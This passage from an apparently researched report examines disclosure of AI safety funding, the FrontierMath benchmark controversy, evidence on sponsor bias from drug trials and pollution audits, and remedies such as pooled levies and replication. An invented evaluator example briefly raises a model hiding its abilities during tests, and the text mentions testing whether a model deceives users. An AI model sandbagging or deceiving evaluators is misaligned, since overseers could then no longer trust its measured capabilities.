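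Foundations must also name their own donors, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. They must state whether a recipient is related to a foundation insider by blood, marriage, adoption or employment. This rule would not have revealed Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei in 2017, because the recipient was OpenAI and Karnofsky worked for the foundation's adviser.

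Groups that raise money from many sources are usually public charities, which file Form 990 instead. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity to name each US organisation it gave more than $5,000 in a year, with the amount and purpose. Charities report foreign grants by region on a separate schedule, so a reader may learn that a charity sent money to Europe but not that it went to a research group in London.

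Donors to public charities get much more privacy. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity to report its largest contributors to the IRS, but it can leave their names and addresses out of the public version. Even in the IRS's version, a charity with broad public support has to list only donors who gave more than $5,000 or 2 per cent of its contributions, whichever is higher. A charity that received $50 million could leave out everyone who gave $1 million or less.

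| Vehicle | Donors | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Public by name | Public, with recipient, sum and purpose |
| Public charity | Large gifts public, names hidden | US recipients of more than $5,000 named |
| Donor-advised fund | Names hidden | Recipients named, but not the account that paid |
| Social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4) | Names hidden, even from the IRS unless it asks | US recipients of more than $5,000 named |
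| Limited liability company | No general duty to publish | No general duty to publish |

Unlike most charities, political organisations must publicly name anyone who gives them $200 or more in a year, according to the IRS's guidance on contributors' identities. But if a donor gives to a social welfare organisation that then pays a political one, the public record may show only the social welfare organisation's name.

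Donor-advised funds are the most important gap in the disclosure of AI safety funding. The charity that hosts them, called the sponsor, reports how many accounts it has, their total holdings, and how much money went in and out, according to the Council on Foundations' *Tax Reporting for Organizations that Hold Donor-Advised Funds*. It doesn't have to publish these figures for each account. A foundation's gift to such a fund is public, but the public can't trace the money after that, which the Institute for Policy Studies criticizes in *Donor-Advised Funds Have More Money Than Ever*. As a result, outsiders can't tell who gave the $14 million that reached the Horizon Institute through two sponsors.

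Defenders of donor-advised funds have some evidence that donors rarely use them to give anonymously. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Few Donor-Advised Fund Grants Are Anonymous, Controversial Study Says* describes research on five sponsors that hold 53 per cent of the assets in these funds. The sponsors supplied the data on condition that only combined totals became public. Even so, a donor can tell the charity who they are while the public has no way to find out.

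Limited liability companies (LLCs) have even fewer disclosure duties. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose one in 2015 for most of their giving. Dana Brakman Reiser explains in *Disruptive Philanthropy* that an LLC can combine grants, investments and political advocacy without following the transparency rules for tax-exempt bodies. The lack of these rules hides little about Coefficient Giving, whose LLC makes no grants itself, but it matters more for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which is also an LLC.

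### Following one grant

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and tests models, received $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. A reader who wants to know whose money this was could look in these places:

1. **Coefficient Giving's grants database.** An entry there would confirm that its staff recommended the grant, but another entity normally pays.
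2. **Good Ventures' Form 990-PF.** If the foundation paid, its return should name Epoch, and the list of contributors should show who gave Good Ventures the money. The return may come late. With an extension, a foundation whose tax year ends in December can file its 2025 return in November 2026, 22 months after a grant made in January 2025.
3. **The sponsors' Form 990s.** Coefficient Giving also recommends grants from donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust. Their returns would show the total each gave Epoch from all its accounts, including any that belong to unrelated donors.
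4. **Epoch's own Form 990.** A gift of exactly $8.5 million would confirm that the money arrived, but the public copy can omit the donor's name.
5. **The payer's investments.** Good Ventures lists its public stocks by name but groups its private companies. A sponsor reports the combined value of all its donor-advised accounts.

If a donor-advised fund paid, the tracing stops at the third step. Moskovitz and Tuna would still be the most likely source, but other donors also give on Coefficient Giving's advice.

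Grants paid through donor-advised funds are the least visible to the public, but this route can also benefit grantees, so secrecy need not be the reason for using it. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts as "public support", while money from Good Ventures does not. US charities often have to show enough public support to avoid the stricter rules for private foundations.

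According to the same document, over 99 per cent of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends eventually go through, so the name of whoever recommended a grant is usually more informative than the name of whoever paid for it. The document also lists Iconiq, which led one of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2025, among the outside institutions that help Coefficient Giving make and recommend grants. Iconiq's part in the grants may be purely administrative, but few readers would look for this connection in a page of practical advice.

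Funding is harder to trace when it passes through intermediaries. A new group that isn't yet a charity may receive its money through an existing one, whose name then appears in the filings. If a grantee regrants money, its tax return has to be checked too. Gyges suspects, for example, that RAND passed $10 million from Coefficient Giving on to METR. If RAND did so through a grant, its Form 990 should list METR and the amount. But the list of grants wouldn't include payments to METR as a contractor, so METR's absence from it wouldn't rule out a payment from RAND.

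### What Coefficient Giving stopped publishing

Open Philanthropy initially promised far more disclosure than the law required. In *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, it complained that key discussions in philanthropy often happen behind closed doors, and it wanted outsiders to learn from its work and criticise it. Some of its early grant pages, including the 2017 page for OpenAI, described personal relationships between its staff and the grantee.

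Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, and removed most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organization's view of what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. It kept a few where people had already discussed the relationship in public or where readers needed to know about it to understand the case for the grant.

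The policy doesn't mention OpenAI, and the note on that grant stayed online, so embarrassment over OpenAI may not have prompted the change, despite the timing. The change leaves readers unable to tell whether a later grant involved a similar relationship. Privacy is a reasonable concern, especially for a grantee who never agreed to have a romance described on a funder's website. But a grant page could say, without naming anyone, that an investigator had a close personal tie to the grantee and whether the investigator was recused.

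Coefficient Giving staff still report their ties internally. The organization's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and the policy discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

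These rules are sensible, but outsiders can't see how often anyone recuses themselves. The public summary also covers only team members' interests, not the AI shares owned by the donors whose money they direct.

GiveWell, which once shared staff with Open Philanthropy, by contrast publishes even relationships it considers relatively unimportant in its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), last updated in May 2025. In *Make CoI Policies Public* (jefftk, 2023), Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio pointed out that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations publish their conflict-of-interest policies, but he couldn't find Open Philanthropy's in full. Coefficient Giving's summary now partly addresses his point.

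Coefficient Giving cut disclosure further in mid-2025, when it stopped writing a summary page for most grants. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the vast majority of grants still appear in its databases, normally within a few months. The databases leave out a few grants whose disclosure could endanger grantees or make their work much less effective, particularly in sensitive political or legal settings. This exception makes sense for an activist under a hostile government, but it is harder to accept for policy work in Washington, where publicity might make the work less effective precisely because voters would want to know who was paying.

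### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, shows how little readers can learn from a funding credit. It is a set of very hard, unpublished problems for testing AI models. Epoch wanted the problems to be new because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being good at mathematics. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

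Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the connection publicly. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

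Epoch then credited OpenAI in an updated version of its paper but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many did not know that an AI company was paying. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. In January 2025, a contractor complained publicly in a post on the forum LessWrong.

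Fortune (2025) reported on 21 January that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, had apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The contract explains only part of the delay. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In December, once it had permission to discuss the partnership, it could also have explained OpenAI's access to the answers.

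None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the reported score was accurate. But according to The Decoder, Glazer said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it ran its own test on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

Epoch set aside 50 problems to test whether a model had learned the answers to the others in training. A model that could really solve a quarter of the whole set should solve about 12 of these 50, and its score would usually fall between 7 and 18. A score of one or two would therefore be strong evidence that it had learned the other answers. The test would be much worse at detecting a small advantage. OpenAI still received the text of the 50 problems, so in principle it could have paid mathematicians to solve them.

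The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it. OpenAI had tested a different version the previous December, possibly with more computing power, and on a different set of problems. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was dishonest about the first one, but the gap is a reason for buyers and journalists not to rely on a developer's own test.

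Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. It kept working with OpenAI, which had already commissioned harder problems.

### Epoch's funding page

Epoch now publishes more about its income than most of its peers. Its funding page lists donors who gave $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount and month. As of November 2026, the donations listed with amounts totalled $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, or 96 per cent, nearly half of it in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Tallinn and his Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $1.2 million.

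A reader can work all this out from Epoch's page in a few minutes. Doing the same from tax returns would take weeks, if it were possible at all. The page lists three pieces of work with OpenAI, three with Google DeepMind and one each with xAI and Anthropic, but it gives no sums for the contracts. Epoch says most of its money comes from grants and donations, so the labs presumably supply less than half. Their share could be 2 per cent or 40 per cent, and the difference would matter to anyone reading Epoch's tests of the labs' models.

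Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor companies. It argues that the shares would gain value if AI advanced quickly, which is when its work would matter most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it creates a conflict of interest because Epoch's findings can affect those companies. The page doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether Epoch owned shares in a company whose model it was testing.

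### What conferences and journals require

Coefficient Giving lets grantees decide whether to name it as a funder in their papers. It tells them to follow the norms of their field, so whether readers see the funding disclosed depends largely on those norms.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to declare who funded the work and any competing interests (related financial activities outside the work). Authors leave this section out of the anonymous version sent to reviewers, who therefore can't take it into account. ICML, another large conference, treats thanks to funders as part of the ordinary acknowledgements. Much AI safety work appears as blog posts, reports or lab documents, which neither conference's rules cover.

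Many medical journals ask for much more, using a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Each author lists all support for the paper itself, with no time limit, and other relevant ties from the past 36 months. The form has separate entries for grants, consulting fees, travel, patents, board seats, shares, and gifts of equipment or services. The committee also expects authors to explain the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data and deciding to publish.

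Under these rules, the first FrontierMath paper would have had to name OpenAI and describe its role. If a secrecy clause prevented that, it would have been a reason to delay publication. The form would reveal less about indirect ties, because it covers the authors' interests but not their funders'. A METR researcher could truthfully report owning no Anthropic shares and list a grant from Tallinn's fund without disclosing that Tallinn owns about 1 per cent of the company.

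### Laws on AI auditors

States have begun to consider rules for AI auditors, in measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. An early version of the California bill would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. The public can use a register like this to see who the auditors are, but can see who funds them only if auditors have to report their funding when they enrol.

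How much such laws reveal about funding will depend on how they define independence. US rules for financial auditors are an obvious model. An accounting firm may not own shares in a company it audits, and it may not audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. But the company can pay for its own audit. An AI law copied from these rules could allow Accenture to take fees from Anthropic, and it would give regulators no reason to ask what METR's donors own. To reveal both kinds of ties, a law would need to require auditors to publish their main sources of income and their large funders' known holdings in the company being audited.

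### What an adequate statement contains

A useful disclosure statement lets a reader judge a funding tie without searching tax returns. It should name the funder and give the amount, the period it covers, and the recipient's yearly budget, since $1 million could be a tiny share of one group's budget and half of another's. It should cover free services, such as the tokens METR received, as well as cash. For a benchmark such as FrontierMath, it should also disclose whether the company being tested has seen the questions or answers.

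Shareholdings take the most work to disclose because a small group can't look up a donor's private investments. It can ask the donor about them and publish any refusal to answer. It should do the same for family ties, giving enough detail to show how close the tie is but leaving out names unless they are needed.

The model below is for an invented evaluator, the Harrow Street Institute, which has tested a model made by an invented lab, Calder AI.

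| Item | Model statement |
|---|---|
| Payer | The Linden Foundation paid for this work through a donor-advised fund at Westport Community Trust. Calder AI paid us nothing. |
| Sum and period | $3.2 million in general support, for January 2026 to December 2027. |
| Share of budget | $1.6 million a year, or 20 per cent of our yearly budget of $8 million. No other donor gives more than 15 per cent. |
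| Free services | Calder AI gave us model access that would have cost $300,000 at its normal prices. |
| Shareholdings | The Linden Foundation told us in June 2026 that it owns Calder AI shares worth $90 million, 6 per cent of its assets. Our staff, our directors and the institute own none. |
| Family and personal ties | One of our 12 evaluators is married to a Calder AI engineer and did not work on this report. Another worked at Calder AI until 2024 and ran two of the nine tests. |
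| Access to the tests | Calder AI saw the general plan but has not received the questions or answers. |
| Control over publication | Calder AI read a draft 14 days before publication and could remove only trade secrets. It removed two paragraphs about training methods, and none of our conclusions depends on them. The Linden Foundation did not see a draft. |

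## How much weight a funding tie should carry

Even a complete disclosure statement leaves readers to decide how much to discount the work. AI safety probably has too few comparable evaluations for anyone to measure how much funders influence the results. Researchers have measured that influence in medicine and pollution control and have studied disclosure in laboratory games, and some of their findings apply to AI.

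### Who pays for drug trials

In the 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The review combines 75 papers, which cover more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

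The usual checks of study methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on random allocation and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Someone reading an AI evaluation with a worrying funding tie should therefore look at the results before the summary.

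*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same combinations of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies fund trials of drugs they already expect to work. A drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its maker paid for the trial. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding.

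Most of this effect arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other practices were changing at the same time.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of ingredients added to infant formula and reports no significant association between the funder and the overall conclusion. But 80 per cent of the industry-funded trials had positive conclusions, compared with 64 per cent of those with other declared funding, a ratio of 1.26, which is close to Cochrane's figures. Only 11 trials had declared non-industry funding, too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

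The evidence on publication applies well to AI safety. An evaluator that runs ten tests and writes up three can mislead readers without falsifying anything, and so can a lab that removes evidence from a report. Evaluators could reduce this risk by registering their tests and pass marks before they start.

The size of the funding effect in drug trials probably doesn't apply to AI evaluations. A drug company sells the product in the trial, while a donor to an AI evaluator may own a small part of a lab and have no say over which models the evaluator tests. Drug trials also use standard outcomes, so researchers can compare hundreds of them, whereas two AI evaluations rarely measure the same thing.

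### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. To keep the auditors honest, the court required them to have relevant degrees, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and said they could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

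*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in 2009 and 2010 on 233 plants chosen at random from 473. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Outside experts rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' visits. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate third of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate.

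According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, when 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants cut their emissions by 28 per cent in response.

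This is stronger evidence than the drug studies, because the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors instead of comparing groups that might have differed anyway. But they changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the rechecks or the higher fee. A pool for AI evaluators might fail if it paid too little for thorough testing, even if it cut the financial tie to the labs.

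The experiment is most relevant to Accenture, which Anthropic chose and pays, and less relevant to METR, which takes no cash from labs. Duflo and colleagues thought their findings applied less to Gujarat's larger, mostly nonprofit auditors, such as engineering colleges, which may have more to lose from a damaged reputation and less need to win business. METR resembles these auditors more than the small private firms in the experiment.

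AI evaluation also has no equivalent of taking a second sample from the same chimney. The experts in Gujarat typically rechecked within a week and measured the same pollutants. Two honest evaluators who ask whether a model would deceive its users may use different tests and disagree, so a gap between their reports is weaker evidence that one of them is biased than a gap between two pollution readings in Gujarat.

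### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosing a conflict of interest can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In the experiment, 147 students played a game about guessing the value of coins in jars. "Estimators" saw each jar briefly from about three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

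The jars held $18.16 on average. These advisers suggested an average of $20.16 when estimators didn't know about the conflict and $24.16 when a note on the advice disclosed it. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses near their university. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand so that nobody could miss it. The table shows the results for advisers who had a conflict.

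| | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Estimator's average estimate | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.37 | $0.87 |

The difference in average estimates could be due to chance, but the other two differences were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that disclosure backfired because advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further studies.

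Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers get a reputation, face penalties or follow strong professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically easy to catch advisers in a deliberate lie. In medicine, a biased doctor usually believes the advice, and patients can't easily prove it wrong. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but whichever side is right about medicine, the reply suggests that disclosure works best where other people can expose bad advice.

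The advisers in these games were anonymous and earned more when their partners guessed too high. Donors rarely pay AI evaluators according to what they conclude, and an evaluator that exaggerated after disclosing a tie would risk its reputation and the support of its other donors. The experiments are therefore a poor reason to disclose less.

The readers' problem is more similar, because a senator's aide who learns that an AI shareholder helped pay for a report still doesn't know how much to discount the report. Cain expects disclosure to help people who see many such reports, including institutional investors and managers in government agencies. A government institute that reads dozens of evaluations could learn which groups are too reassuring, but most newspaper readers see too few to learn this.

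Warnings also fail to remove the influence of a number that people have already seen. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down, but it influenced them about as much as the others. A headline figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe may likewise influence readers who know who paid for it.

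### A reason to check

A group's funding ties affect how much its word counts as evidence for a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An unbiased evaluator would approve 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, so its approval would raise the reader's confidence in the model's safety from 50 to 82 per cent. An evaluator biased towards reassurance might approve 98 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, so its approval would raise that confidence to only 62 per cent.

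That is still a rise, so the biased evaluator's approval is weak evidence of safety. If the same evaluator rejected the model, the reader should be 95 per cent confident that it was unsafe, compared with 89 per cent after a rejection from the unbiased evaluator, because the biased evaluator had a reason to approve it.

This reasoning only works if the reader knows the direction of the bias. In medicine the direction is usually clear. Lundh told UCSF (2012) that when an industry-sponsored study compared two drugs, the sponsor's drug most often did best. Rival companies would therefore tend to get opposite answers to the same question.

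Funders can bias AI safety research towards either reassuring or alarming results. A shareholder in a lab may prefer findings that its models are safe. A donor who fears AI may be more willing to renew a grant that has produced alarming results. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both interests, and outsiders can't easily tell which is stronger. Before they see a finding, readers should therefore predict which result each funder would prefer. If they can't, the funding gives them no grounds for adjusting the finding towards safety or danger, though they may still want someone else to check it.

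Giving for charitable reasons doesn't make a funder neutral either. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes a comparison in which 85 per cent of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 72 per cent of those funded by nonprofits and similar institutions and 50 per cent of those funded by government. Nonprofits may hope that a treatment works even if they don't sell it. But industry trials tended to be at later stages, when researchers had more reason to expect success, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of funding.

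### A procedure for weighing ties

Once readers have written down which result each payer would prefer, they can work through five questions:

1. How direct is the tie? A lab that pays an evaluator can stop paying after a bad report. A donor who owns shares in the lab has to notice the report, care about its effect on the shares and be willing to punish the evaluator for it.
2. What share of the group's budget does the payer supply? Losing 5 per cent is unpleasant, while losing 60 per cent could close the group. Among the most cited clinical trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92.1 per cent of those with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80.1 per cent of those with mixed funding. Other differences between the trials could explain this, so it is only weak support for counting shares.
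3. How much does the payer stand to gain or lose from this particular finding? A large shareholder in Anthropic has a stake in a report on Claude, but almost none in a study of respirators.
4. What safeguards exist? Useful ones include a right to publish, advance registration of tests, and a rule that keeps staff with close ties away from the work.
5. Can others check the result? If anyone can repeat the test, readers don't need to rely much on the group's independence.

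The last question can outweigh the other four. A computer-verified proof is equally valid whoever paid the mathematician, but the value of a confidential interview with a lab's engineers depends almost entirely on trust in the interviewer.

### The exposure formula

A simple formula combines the second and third questions. Let *s* be the share of a group's income that comes from a funder, *a* the share of the funder's assets in one company, and *d* the fall in that company's share price. If the funder cuts all its grants in proportion to its losses, the group loses

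*s* × *a* × *d*

of its income. For a group with 20 per cent of its income from a funder that has 40 per cent of its assets in one company, a halving of the share price would cost 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.04, or 4 per cent of income.

Epoch AI is much more exposed. Coefficient Giving supplied 96 per cent of the donations whose amounts Epoch discloses. If all of that came from Good Ventures, and Anthropic made up between 18 and 45 per cent of the foundation's portfolio, a halving of Anthropic's shares would cost Epoch between 9 and 22 per cent of its donations. The loss would probably be a smaller share of Epoch's total income, because it also earns money from contracts.

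The formula measures how much a group depends on a company's fortunes, not how much the group would gain by flattering the company. Few reports could halve a share price, and a 5 per cent fall would cost the group in the first example only 0.4 per cent of its income.

But an angry funder could withdraw completely rather than cut grants in proportion to its losses, costing the group 20 per cent of its income instead of 4. A funder that fears AI might instead give more after a frightening report, even though its shares had fallen.

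The formula also treats each funder and each company separately, which can make a group look safer than it is. Suppose the funder's other assets include technology shares and fall by 20 per cent when the company's price halves. The group would lose 6.4 per cent of its income. If another funder supplied 30 per cent of the group's income and had half its assets in the same company, that would add 7.5 percentage points to that loss, even if nothing else in the second funder's portfolio fell.

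An evaluator can lose things that don't appear in its accounts, such as access to unreleased models, friendships with a lab's staff and the prospect of a job there. These have to be weighed separately from funding.

### An evaluator's report on a model

Suppose the Harrow Street Institute, the invented evaluator from the model disclosure statement, reports that Calder AI's new model does not hide its abilities during tests. Calder would welcome this result, and so would the Linden Foundation, as a Calder shareholder.

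Readers have little reason to worry about Linden's money. Linden supplies 20 per cent of the institute's budget and has 6 per cent of its own assets in Calder, so if Calder's shares lost half their value, the institute would lose 0.6 per cent of its income, or about $48,000 a year.

The free access from Calder matters more. It is worth $300,000, less than 4 per cent of the institute's budget, but the institute could not test an unreleased model without it.

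The limits on what Calder could remove from the report are a good safeguard. But a former Calder employee ran two of the nine tests, and nobody outside the institute has the questions. A sceptical reader should ask another team to repeat those two tests, and ask whether the institute left any tests out of the report. Until then, the report is moderate evidence that the model is safe.

If the institute had instead found that the model hid its abilities, the ties to Calder would be a reason to take the finding more seriously. A reader would then need to ask whether Linden or the institute's other donors fund it because they fear AI.

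### A policy paper by a grantee

Policy papers need different checks. A think tank might publish a paper recommending that every developer of advanced models pay for outside safety tests, while getting 60 per cent of its income from a donor who fears AI and has 30 per cent of their assets in a frontier lab. If the lab's shares halved and the donor cut their giving in proportion to their losses, the think tank would lose 9 per cent of its income.

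A donor who fears AI would want the tests this paper recommends, and as a shareholder could also profit if the requirement costs the lab's rivals more than the lab. The funding tie is therefore a stronger reason for suspicion than it would be if the paper called for a ban on the lab's most advanced models. A ban would address the donor's fears but reduce the value of the shares.

Readers who suspect that funding biased the proposal should check its specific claims. They can recalculate what the tests would cost a small company, see whether the proposal exempts such companies, and look for evidence that outside tests have caught problems that labs missed. They can't check in the same way whether the extra safety is worth the cost, because that depends partly on values, and the authors may hold the same values regardless of who funds them.

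Readers can check the whole argument themselves, so the funding tie should count for less here than it does with a confidential evaluation. The greater danger is in what the think tank doesn't write. It may never study whether the same money would do more good if spent on security at the labs, or publish a draft that concludes the tests are useless. Reading a paper from a group with different funders is a better remedy for such omissions than rereading this one for bias.

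### Comparing the remedies

Most proposals for reducing the influence of funders do one of four things.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | A lab's power to cut its evaluator's pay | The lab's choice of evaluator and control of access |
| Random assignment | An evaluator's incentive to please a lab to win more work | Friendships, and biases that all evaluators share |
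| Government funding | Dependence on labs and on donors who own shares | The government's own interests |
| Replication | The chance that a biased result goes unnoticed | Bias in which questions researchers ask |

A pooled levy could raise enough money at very little cost to the labs. A 0.1 per cent charge on the $95 billion Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026 would have produced $95 million, more than METR's donors had recently committed over six months. Duflo and colleagues proposed that Gujarat charge its plants for the audits and treat failure to pay as an offence. The AI industry's existing pool, the AI Safety Fund, is voluntary and much smaller.

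Random assignment would help even with very few evaluators. If a lab chooses among three and prefers lenient ones, an evaluator that writes a harsh report could lose all its future work there. If a regulator draws one of the three at random each time, each has a one-in-three chance of being picked, whatever it wrote before. According to 3ie, which funded the Gujarat study, the state's regulator adopted random assignment and rechecks in January 2015. But Gujarat had more interested auditors than the experiment needed, while few groups can test the most advanced AI models. Labs would also have to admit whichever group was drawn, and would probably resist giving several outside teams access to their secrets.

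Both remedies need a legal authority that uses its powers. In the experiment, about 30 per cent of plants in the new system submitted no audit, and the regulator often did not punish them. The researchers also tested extra government inspections, which more than doubled the number of visits. The regulator cited more plants for violations but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. A government could likewise fund excellent AI evaluations and fail to act on the results.

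Public money has other weaknesses as a source of independence. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may prefer reassuring reports, and a new administration can cut the budget. But governments have different interests from donors and labs, so a group funded by all three is harder for any one of them to influence.

Replication works no matter who pays for the original test. Suppose a second team repeats a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, as in Gujarat, and always recognises a false result. An evaluator that falsified one test would have a 20 per cent chance of being caught. With five false results, the chance would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. In Gujarat, rechecks added about $180 per plant each year, on top of roughly $400 for doing the audits properly. They would cost far more in AI, because the second team would need its own access to the model and enough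 expertise to tell a biased result from an honest disagreement.

Labs could start with replication, since it needs no new law and they could allow it in the terms of the access they already grant. It would be easiest for models that anyone can download, because outside researchers can repeat published tests without permission. For unreleased models, a lab could still refuse to admit a second team, so a voluntary system would work least well for the labs with the most to hide.
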